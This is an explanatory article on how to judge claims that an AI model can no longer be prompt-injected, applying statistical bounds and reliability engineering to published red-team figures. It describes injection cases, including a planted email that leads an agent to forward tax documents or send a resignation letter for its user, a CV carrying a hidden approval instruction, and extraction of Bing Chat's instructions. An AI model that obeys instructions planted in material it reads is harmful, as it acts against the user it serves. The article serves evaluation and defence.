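# How to judge a claim that an AI model can no longer be prompt-injected

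## What the claim says and what would make it testable

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, an AI model that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. The attacker supplies text that makes the software depart from what its user or operator asked for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates the name to 2022. The problem has become more serious with the spread of agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. An attack that would make a chatbot give a bad answer may make an agent send an email or move money.

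Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to summarize her unread emails, and one of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward her tax documents to an outside address. The assistant has to read that email to do its job. If it treats the instruction as hers, it will send the documents, even though nobody has stolen her password or broken into anything. This example comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent. The post also describes a demonstration in which an attack program built by OpenAI put an email in a test inbox, with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

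Both cases are indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the assistant and plants text in material that it will read while working. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its operator's instructions. The victim was the operator, since Liu was the user.

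A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance by writing malware that it would otherwise refuse to write. Many writers use the term interchangeably with prompt injection. *ChatGPT Prompt Injection*, a guide by the network security company Akamai, treats "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, and the two do overlap in some cases. But the woman with the mailbox is the victim of the attack and isn't trying to get around anyone's rules. A model could refuse every request for malware and still forward her tax documents.

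To interpret nearly any figure that companies publish, readers need to know whether it describes a model or a product. A model is the trained network, and a product is that model plus the software around it, including safeguards such as classifiers that scan what the model reads or block what it is about to do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested its browser agent both ways against an attacker with 100 attempts per test environment. With the model Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of the attacks it encountered succeeded; with improved safeguards, 1.4% did. The surrounding software can also introduce vulnerabilities. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, that could let an injection run unauthorised code. The flaws lay in how the framework connected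 the model's output to its tools, so a better model would not have fixed them.

### Claims that the problem is solved, and denials

The boldest wording of 2026 was a headline in The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, published in July after the release of Claude Opus 5. The article reported that attacks had failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, but only with a set of safeguards called auto mode switched on. Anthropic's Boris Cherny was more cautious, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That description compares Opus 5 with earlier Claude models and does not rule out successful attacks.

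In the same month, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of the direct injections written by GPT-Red, an attack model trained for the purpose. In August OpenAI added results for indirect attacks to its documentation, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their average success rate against Sol as 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The tests differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the woman with the mailbox would want to know the rate for indirect attacks. Figures from October also show a higher failure rate on indirect attacks than on direct ones. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and, citing a blog's reading of OpenAI's documentation, 97.13% of indirect ones.

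A public challenge provides a different sort of evidence. Participants made about 6,000 attempts to subvert an assistant that reads email, and nobody won.

Several sources deny such claims. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it with scams and social engineering. The same month, David C wrote that it may never be totally mitigated, because language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and told readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, called the problem unsolved at a trade conference in June 2026. The most interesting denial, from Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, took the Opus 5 results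 into account. Schneier quoted the model's benchmark scores with approval, then wrote that prevention is "impossible in the general case" but that defenders are getting much better at specific cases.

The claim that prompt injection is impossible to prevent needs evidence too. When Schneier made it, a reader replied that the paper behind it is about jailbreaks and proves nothing about injection, and that a different kind of model might separate trusted from untrusted text.

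The two camps are mostly talking about different things, though. OpenAI can belong to both without contradicting itself because its 0.05% figure measures how often certain attacks work, while "never fully solved" is about whether any attack works. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer than the December 2025 statements from OpenAI and the NCSC and may have made them outdated, but a low success rate on a given set of attacks wouldn't be enough to show that.

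### Why no test can confirm the claim as it stands

The claim that a model can no longer be prompt-injected means that no text an attacker could put in front of the system would work, whatever its language, format or length, and whatever task the user sets. A test can try only some of those texts. One successful attack refutes the claim, but no number of failed attacks proves it, because an untried text might still work. David C makes the related point that filters that look for known attack phrases cannot keep up, because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack.

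Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same malicious email may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. An attack therefore has a probability of working, and strict immunity would require that probability to be zero for every possible text. No developer measures that, and probably no one could.

A test in which no attack succeeds gives a null result. How informative that result is depends on the test's detection power, the probability that the test finds a weakness if there is one. If an assistant has a flaw that one hostile email in 500 would trigger, and each email's chance is independent, a test with 100 hostile emails finds the flaw with a probability of 1 − (499/500)^100, or about 18%. The tester will most likely see no successful attacks even though the assistant is flawed. With 1,500 emails, the probability of finding the flaw is about 95%.

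That calculation assumes that the emails could trigger the flaw. If only instructions inside a calendar invitation can trigger it, neither 1,500 emails nor 15,000 will reveal it. A large set of attacks may also contain few distinct ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, who used two automated attack tools on the same small model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested it against three unfamiliar attacks. The version trained on the larger collection was compromised in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the version trained on the smaller one in at most 11. The researchers attribute this partly to the tools finding one trick that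 works and then repeatedly rewording it. Forty tasks is a small test, but the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they ran. A vendor who reports thousands of failed attacks should therefore be able to say how many of them were distinct.

### A claim with six blanks

A claim that a test can bear on has to give up the word "no attack" and say which attacks. It might take this form:

*As of (date), an attacker of (this kind), with (this access) and (this many attempts), does not get (this system) to do (this harm).*

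Somebody else can repeat the test and find that sentence false. Each blank is there because results change, sometimes drastically, when its content changes.

**The system.** The claim should specify the setting and which safeguards were on, as well as the model, because the same model can perform differently in different settings. VentureBeat reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but in a graphical interface, where the model works a screen as a person would, the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a smaller gap. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security, cites OpenAI's own scores of 1.000 for attacks that arrive through connectors (links to outside apps) and 0.910, a 9% failure rate, for attacks that arrive through function calls (the requests by which a model operates other software).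 A headline about the model could use either score.

**The attacker.** Some tests use a fixed list of attacks written beforehand. An adaptive attacker instead changes the attack in response to the defence and to earlier failures. If the first email gets no reaction, the attacker rewrites it, tries again, and keeps whatever brings the assistant closer to obeying. The researchers whose experiment Help Net Security describes also built a defence, called PIPETTE, and tested it against both kinds of attacker. Off-the-shelf attacks got through on less than half a percent of attempts on average. Attackers that kept rewriting for around 250 tries broke up to 10% of 40 tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of attempts and the second a share of tasks, and the team had picked those 40 tasks because they were known weak spots. Still, anyone who had seen only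 the first figure would have thought the defence much stronger.

**Access** covers what the attacker can write and see. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. The attack program in OpenAI's December 2025 post could also read the target's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders, and use it to improve the next attempt. A null result against an attacker with that access is stronger evidence than one against an attacker who sees only whether the attack worked. Security researchers use the term "threat model" for a full statement of what the attacker knows, controls and can observe, what resources it has, and what counts as success.

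Most of the confusion is about the number of attempts, because there are several ways to count them. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in graphical interfaces for the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release. An attack tool made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Each scenario was a test situation with a user task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful goal. Without safeguards, and with the model reasoning in writing before it acted, 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was therefore 0.54% by attempts, 7% by scenarios, and 7.5% within that one scenario. The last number is the most relevant for someone whose daily work resembles that scenario.

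Success within *k* attempts is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For Opus 4.5, an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the formula 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k* would give 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The measured 63% is much lower, presumably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. The single-attempt rate alone is therefore not enough to work out the risk from a persistent attacker.

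People disagree about how many attempts are realistic. Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers do not know the details of the deployment they target and risk detection with each attempt. But Anthropic also notes in the same system card that one text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. The attacker only has to write the text once, and each time an agent reads it counts as another attempt. If the text works once in a thousand readings and agents read the page 100,000 times, the attack will succeed about 100 times.

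A testable claim specifies what harm counts as a successful attack. A test might count an attack as successful when the model repeats a certain phrase, or only when it has actually sent money. OpenAI says that most earlier automated testing found simple failures of the first sort, while its newer attack program could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. Many counts leave out another harm, that the assistant stops working, though this is enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt someone's work. In an experiment described by Help Net Security, the detection tool PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks of one type than PIPETTE did, but the agent using PromptGuard completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time, because the tool threw out whole documents along with the suspicious text.

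Defenders have already used prompt injection to stop AI agents. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that the firm Tracebit planted short texts in decoy credentials to trigger the safety rules of AI agents sent to break into a simulated company network. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without a planted text and in none of the runs with one. This fits the definition of prompt injection, even though the outcome was welcome, because text from another party stopped the agents from doing what their operators had asked. A claim of immunity that covers only hijackings would leave out cases like this.

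The claim needs a date, because attackers learn and companies change both their models and their safeguards. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's May 2026 system card that no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 129 browser environments with safeguards on and written reasoning off. The Opus 5 card, published in July, lists one successful attack in 129 scenarios for Opus 4.8 in the same mode. The safeguards may have differed between the two tests, and one scenario is a small difference, but the reported result for Opus 4.8 was no longer zero after about two months.

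### The blanks filled in for Opus 5

The Decoder's headline rests on the browser test in the Opus 5 system card, which is detailed enough to fill in the form.

| Blank | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Claude Opus 5 in the product Claude Cowork, with auto mode on: one layer flags suspicious text on its way in, another blocks dangerous actions on their way out |
| Attacker | Professional red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses |
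| Access | Text in material that the model views through screenshots or page reads; Anthropic chose environments in which the model always sees the attack |
| Attempts | 10 in each of 129 scenarios, so 1,290 for each of two settings (with and without written reasoning) |
| Harm | The attacker's goal in each scenario, as verified by a program inside the test environment |
| Date | July 2026 |

In this form, the claim is that none of the 1,290 attempts by professionals in each setting, across 129 prepared browser tasks, got Opus 5 with auto mode to do what the attacker wanted. That is a good result, and better than it may look, because in ordinary use many attacks would never reach the model. But the claim is much narrower than the headline. It does not cover the model without safeguards, against which attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 tasks when it reasoned in writing, or an attacker who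 makes more than ten attempts at a task.

The entry for the attacker is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but describes the environments as curated and already containing their attacks, so it is unclear how much anyone reworked those attacks against Opus 5 with auto mode on. For earlier models, the company had also reported a live bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who attacked the newest model directly and reported weaknesses. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when that model's card came out.

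## What zero successful attacks says about the failure rate

In the browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. A system that fails in 1% of such scenarios would produce the same result 27% of the time, because 0.99^129 is about 0.27. A system that fails in 10% of them would produce it about once in 800,000 tests. The result therefore rules out high failure rates but not low ones. Medical statisticians, who often have to interpret series of operations without complications, have a simple formula for the highest failure rate that is still consistent with such a result.

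### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that an attack succeeds and *n* the number of attacks in the test. Suppose for now that the attacks are independent, so that the failure of one does not change the chances of the next. One attack fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a null result would have a probability of only 5%:

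(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medical readers in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a certain complication can exclude only complication rates above 3%.

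The exact formula gives an upper limit of 2.3% for the 129 scenarios and 0.05% for the roughly 6,000 failed attempts in the public challenge with the email assistant. A rate of 0.05% means 5 successes in 10,000 hostile messages, so at that rate an attacker who sent 10,000 messages would almost certainly get at least one through.

The 2.3% is an upper bound on the failure rate, which may be one in a million or zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 2.3%, a test of this size would produce at least one successful attack at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below 2.3%, which would depend on what one believed before the test. For 99% confidence, replacing the 3 in the shortcut with 4.6 raises the bound for 129 scenarios to 3.5%.

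Under this rule, a tester needs about 3,000 failed attacks in a row to support a failure rate below one in 1,000, and about 3 million to support a rate below one in a million.

The formula also assumes the tester notices every success. In the browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether attacks had worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes this grader as having "near-perfect recall", which means it misses very few successful attacks. A grader that missed half of them would double the bound, from 2.3% to 4.6% in a test of 129 scenarios.

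### Attempts that repeat one another

The professionals who attacked Opus 5 made ten attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 in each setting. With *n* = 1,290, the bound would fall to 0.23%, a tenth of the earlier figure. The right bound depends on what the reader wants to know.

If the ten attempts in a scenario were independent of each other, 0.23% is a valid bound on the average success rate of one attempt across those 129 scenarios. But the woman with the mailbox wants to know about her own tasks, which are not among them. Ten attempts in one scenario may all have failed for the same reason, perhaps because the task never called for the tool that the attacker needed. In that case, they are hardly better evidence about her tasks than one attempt would be. Statisticians call a group of attempts like this a cluster, and they have a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent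 attempts that would carry the same information:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of attempts per cluster, and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes from different clusters) to 1 (always the same). With 1,290 attempts in clusters of ten, a *ρ* of 0.1 gives an effective sample of 679 and a bound of 0.44%. A *ρ* of 0.5 gives an effective sample of 235 and a bound of 1.3%. At a *ρ* of 1, the effective sample is 129, and the bound is back at 2.3%. These figures are approximate. The tester can't estimate *ρ* when every attack failed, because the outcomes don't vary, and has to use a value from tests in which some attacks succeeded or assume the worst case, a *ρ* of 1.

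Opus 4.5's results on tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen show how much this can matter. Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, had 200 attempts per scenario. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons in writing before it acts, no attack succeeded, even without safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that the model had "fully saturated this benchmark". The other success rates within 200 attempts in the same results (14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%) are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 scenarios, like the later one for Opus 5. That would make 2,800 failed attempts and a bound of 0.11% on the success rate per attempt. But for someone with a new task, *n* is the number of scenarios, 14, and the data would be compatible with an attacker who breaks up to 19% of new tasks, given 200 attempts at each.

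The results for the same model without extended thinking suggest that the number of independent tests is closer to 14 (the scenarios) than to 2,800 (the attempts). Single attempts succeeded 0.71% of the time. If they had been independent and equally likely to work in every scenario, 76% of the scenarios would have had at least one success within 200 attempts. Instead, all the successes came from 4 of the 14 scenarios (28.6%).

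Attacks can also cluster by wording. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, analyses the successful attacks from a large public competition. The researchers converted each attack's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked attacks on different targets whose numbers were nearly the same. They found groups of near-copies that had worked against several models and for many harmful goals. One template, which needed only a new goal swapped in, worked for 58% of the goals on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. If a developer trains a model to ignore that template, thousands of attacks based on it may fail together, and those failures would be little more evidence of security than a single failure. The same problem appeared in the experiment with two automated attack tools that Help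 Net Security described, where the larger collection of attacks led to the weaker defence.

For similar reasons, repeating a test on the same scenarios adds less evidence than testing new ones. If the 129 browser environments that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.8 were the same ones used for Opus 5, zero successful attacks on each model does not amount to zero in 258 independent scenarios. Anthropic also curated the scenarios instead of drawing them at random from what users do, so the 2.3% bound strictly applies only to tasks chosen in the same way.

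### Why more attempts help less than expected

The clearest published evidence of uneven difficulty comes from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which measures success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025) transcribed Anthropic's launch chart for Opus 4.5 in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The table adds the predicted success rate within ten attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success. For 100 attempts, the same calculation predicts over 99% for every model.

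| Model, with reasoning on | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, if independent | 100 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% |

Every measured curve lies below the prediction, and for Opus 4.5 the gap is much wider at a hundred attempts than at ten. Differences in difficulty between targets produce this pattern, because the attacker succeeds early against the vulnerable targets and makes further attempts on the rest.

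A simple model reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly. Suppose each attack has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. One attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 34.1% of the time, and a hundred attempts 63.0% of the time. The figures would look almost the same if attacks on the other 37% worked once in 10,000 attempts instead of never, so they can't establish that the model is immune in those cases. The change would add less than half a percentage point to the result at 100 attempts, which nobody would notice, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts would break almost two thirds of those targets.

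In this benchmark, an attempt is one query with an attack from a fixed pool, and a target counts as broken once any query has worked. Gray Swan chose attacks that had already succeeded against several models, which is why The Decoder described them as "very strong". The benchmark in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* has 4,700 attacks for 44 harmful goals, or about 107 per goal, so a hundred attempts per goal would nearly use up a pool of that size. The last column is therefore closer to the share of targets for which somebody had already written a working attack than to the success rate of a person who uses a hundred attempts to learn about one target. Anthropic similarly wrote that attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better.

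The system card charts two versions of the benchmark. One covers only indirect attacks, and the other adds direct injections and jailbreaks, which raised all the success rates. A figure from this benchmark may therefore not be the success rate for hostile emails and web pages.

Newer models have a much lower attack success rate on the first attempt, but the curve has the same shape. In figures Schneier quoted from a later Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 3.0%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%, and independence would give 7.2%. These are large improvements on Opus 4.5, though the benchmarks differ. At a rate of 0.2%, 129 independent attempts would all fail 77% of the time, so a test of that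 size could easily have found no successful attacks on Opus 5.

Uneven difficulty is particularly misleading when a tester happens to pick scenarios in which attacks rarely succeed. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a baseline attacker made 50 attempts in each of 21 scenarios against an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three in which it never succeeded. Someone who had tested only those three would have seen 150 failed attacks in a row and calculated an upper bound of 2% on the attack success rate.

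### When the attacker improves

All these bounds apply only to further attempts of the same kind by the same sort of attacker. Real attackers look for a message that works and then send it again, rather than drawing messages at random from the tester's collection.

Suppose that 5,900 of 6,000 attempts in a challenge came from people who typed the first thing they thought of, and 100 came from skilled attackers. The bound of 0.05% would apply to all the attempts combined. For the skilled attackers alone, *n* would be 100 and the bound about 3%. An organiser who wants a tight bound on experts' success rate needs thousands of attempts by experts, however many other people take part.

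GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate differed widely between two sources of attacks. It failed on 0.05% of the direct injections that OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red wrote. On the Gray Swan benchmark that Schneier quoted, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. The average success rate per attempt must have been at least a fifteenth of that, or 1.3%, more than 25 times OpenAI's figure. The Gray Swan attacks were indirect, so the tests differ in more than the attacker's skill. Still, nobody could have calculated the second result from the first.

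Opus 4.5 also had zero successful attacks in tasks on a computer screen. Anthropic said in the same system card that it would develop stronger attacks because the existing ones no longer succeeded. For the later Opus 4.6, the published success rate in a graphical interface was 78.6% within 200 attempts. This makes the earlier zero poor evidence that attacks of this type had stopped working on Claude models. It doesn't prove that Opus 4.5 was equally weak, because Opus 4.6 is a different model and the attack tool and reasoning mode may also have differed.

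### From a null result to a degree of belief

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Someone deciding whether to give an assistant access to a mailbox may instead want to know how likely it is that the assistant still has a serious weakness. To work that out, they also need to know how likely a weakness seemed before the test (the prior) and how likely the test was to find one if it existed (its detection power).

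Bayes' theorem connects them. It is easiest to state in odds, where a probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If there is a weakness, the test misses it with a probability of 1 − power. If there is none, a null result is certain. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1 − power, so:

odds of a weakness after a null result = prior odds × (1 − detection power)

If the prior probability of a weakness is 90% and the test has a detection power of 13%, a null result lowers the odds of a weakness from 9 to 9 × 0.87 = 7.83, and the probability only to 89%. With a power of 84%, the odds fall to 9 × 0.16 = 1.44 and the probability to 59%, so a weakness is still more likely than not. Both power values come from AI companies' work on trained attack models.

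| Probability of a weakness before the test | After a null result, 13% power | 84% power | 99% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 59% | 8% |
| 50% | 47% | 14% | 1% |

In principle, several weak tests can replace a strong one. About 13 null results from tests with 13% power would reduce the odds as much as one null result from a test with 84% power. This works only if each test would catch weaknesses that the others miss. Running the same test 13 times with the same attacks would reduce the odds little more than running it once.

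The case for a prior of 90% comes from the competition that Zou and colleagues describe, in which participants broke all 22 models. If someone starts with no opinion and sees the same outcome in all *n* trials, a standard formula gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next outcome will match. Here that is 23/24, or 96%. Somewhat less than 96% seems reasonable, because the new model may differ from the old ones in ways that matter and the 22 included several closely related models. A reader who thinks that recent training methods have changed the situation can start from 50%, as in the second row of the table. The two readers then disagree about the prior, and a test with high detection power would settle most of that disagreement.

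Estimating a test's power requires a definition of "weakness," such as an attack that a professional could find in a week. If a weakness is any text that would ever work, nobody can say how likely a test is to find one, so the formula can't be used.

Using only the upper bound would avoid these judgements, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that have not yet occurred in the data, warns that bounds chosen out of caution can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose that one assistant withstood all 129 attacks in its test, and another failed on 10 of 1,000. The upper bound is 2.3% for the first and about 1.7% for the second. A buyer who compared the bounds would choose the assistant that failed ten times, because its test was longer. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means stating a prior based on everything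 one knows and reporting the whole range of plausible rates.

### Lessons from software that must not fail

Long before language models existed, engineers had to work out what a test that finds no failures shows. Aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in some flight-control systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* whether testing could ever show that software met such a requirement.

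They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. If the software has then run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. To have an even chance of getting through a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure, which is over 100,000 years.

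The formula also applies to attacks if one counts attempts instead of hours. After 6,000 failed attempts, the chance that the next 6,000 will all fail is about 50%, and for the next 60,000 it is about 9%. These odds are less reassuring than the 0.05% bound sounds, although both follow from the same data.

A more general version of the formula includes prior belief, which works like extra failure-free hours before the test began. That belief needs a basis, such as experience with similar products or a design that is easy to analyse. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but is willing to test for only a thousand. That observer essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start. A developer who claims a very low injection rate after a modest test is in the same position, and critics can reasonably ask what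 the developer's belief is based on.

Littlewood and Strigini also warned that test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, and that reliability in one environment does not predict reliability in another. Engineers can at least study the conditions in which an aircraft flies, but an AI agent receives messages from attackers who will change their messages if the first ones fail.

Another of Littlewood and Strigini's arguments applies to safeguards with several layers, like the two in auto mode. They discussed computer programs that separate teams write for the same task, so that one can catch the other's errors. Even programs developed independently fail together more often than the product of their individual failure rates, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Similarly, an attack that fools a classifier may well be harder than average for the next layer. If two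 layers each miss 1% of attacks, more than one attack in 10,000 may therefore pass both, so the combined system has to be tested as a whole.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so other doubts became more important, such as whether the software that runs the test and judges its results can be trusted. Automated attacks on AI models have reached a similar point. A company can run a million attempts overnight, but the bound of three in a million will mean little if the attempts resemble each other or the grader misses some successes. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought the 1993 paper set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it can shift.

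### Counting what has appeared only once

A tester who finds no successful attack may still have seen other informative things. Ecologists use such information to estimate how many species they have missed. Suppose a biologist catches 1,000 insects in a forest, and 30 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch. The Good–Turing estimator, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next insect will belong to a new species at 30/1,000, or 3%. The reasoning is that any of the 1,000 insects could have been the last one caught. It would have belonged to a new species if and only if the catch contained no other specimen of that species, which is true for 30 of the insects.

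Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds many generated inputs to software to find bugs. An input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the code might be its species. The method is useful precisely when the fuzzer has found no bug. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines the residual risk as the probability that the next input reveals a bug, and notes that this can't exceed the probability that the next input reaches new code. Böhme's estimate of the chance of reaching new code is therefore also a ceiling on the chance of finding a bug.

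To use the method on an AI agent, a tester would have to decide what counts as a species. The tester could use kinds of reaction, such as ignoring the hostile instruction, warning the user, asking for confirmation, or starting to obey and then stopping. Successful attacks wouldn't work as species, because a null result contains none and the estimate would be zero whatever the size of the test. Code paths wouldn't work either, because a language model has no separate branch of code for each way to fool it. If 1,000 attempts produced 12 kinds of reaction that occurred only once, the chance of a new kind on the next attempt would be about 1.2%. A successful hijack would be a new kind, since none had occurred in the test. The figure would depend heavily on how finely the tester divided the reactions, but it would distinguish a test in which the agent refused every attack in the same way from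 one in which unusual reactions kept appearing.

The ceiling holds when the source of attempts stays the same, but many fuzzers change as they run. They keep inputs that reached new code and build the next ones from them, much as an adaptive attacker keeps the email that came closest to working. Böhme (2018) ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a cumulative 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk when the search adapts. The fuzzer's chance of finding a given bug rises as it adapts, while the estimate relies on data from before it adapted. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes new estimators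 to correct for this, but they are designed for fuzzers. A human attacker who has a new idea on the second day changes the search in ways that are much harder to model.

### Forecasting from attacks that almost never work

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to predict rare failures of language models. It relies on the randomness of their output. An attack that failed once may have had no chance of success or a chance of one in 500, and sending it many times shows which. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, and uses it to forecast how likely the worst query is to succeed in a much larger set than the one tested.

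They measure the elicitation probability of every query in a test set of, for example, 1,000 queries, then look only at the ten highest values. In theory, under fairly general conditions, the extreme end of a distribution follows one of a few standard shapes. The researchers assume the shape is the one called the Gumbel distribution. If they are right, the score −log(−log *p*) of the worst query rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the ten points and extend it.

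Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 hostile emails works once in 10,000 readings, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000. These probabilities are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. On the straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of emails. The worst of 10,000 emails should then work with a probability of 10^−2.25, or about once in 180 readings, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 50. Sending each of the 1,000 emails once would very probably have produced no successful attacks, so it would not have revealed this trend.

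Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, which are jailbreaks, not prompt injections. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this forecast, the method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, underestimated the risk 72% of the time. In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they drew 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted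 whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

The study also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If an attacker sends 10,000 different emails that each have a one in 5,000 chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 86%.

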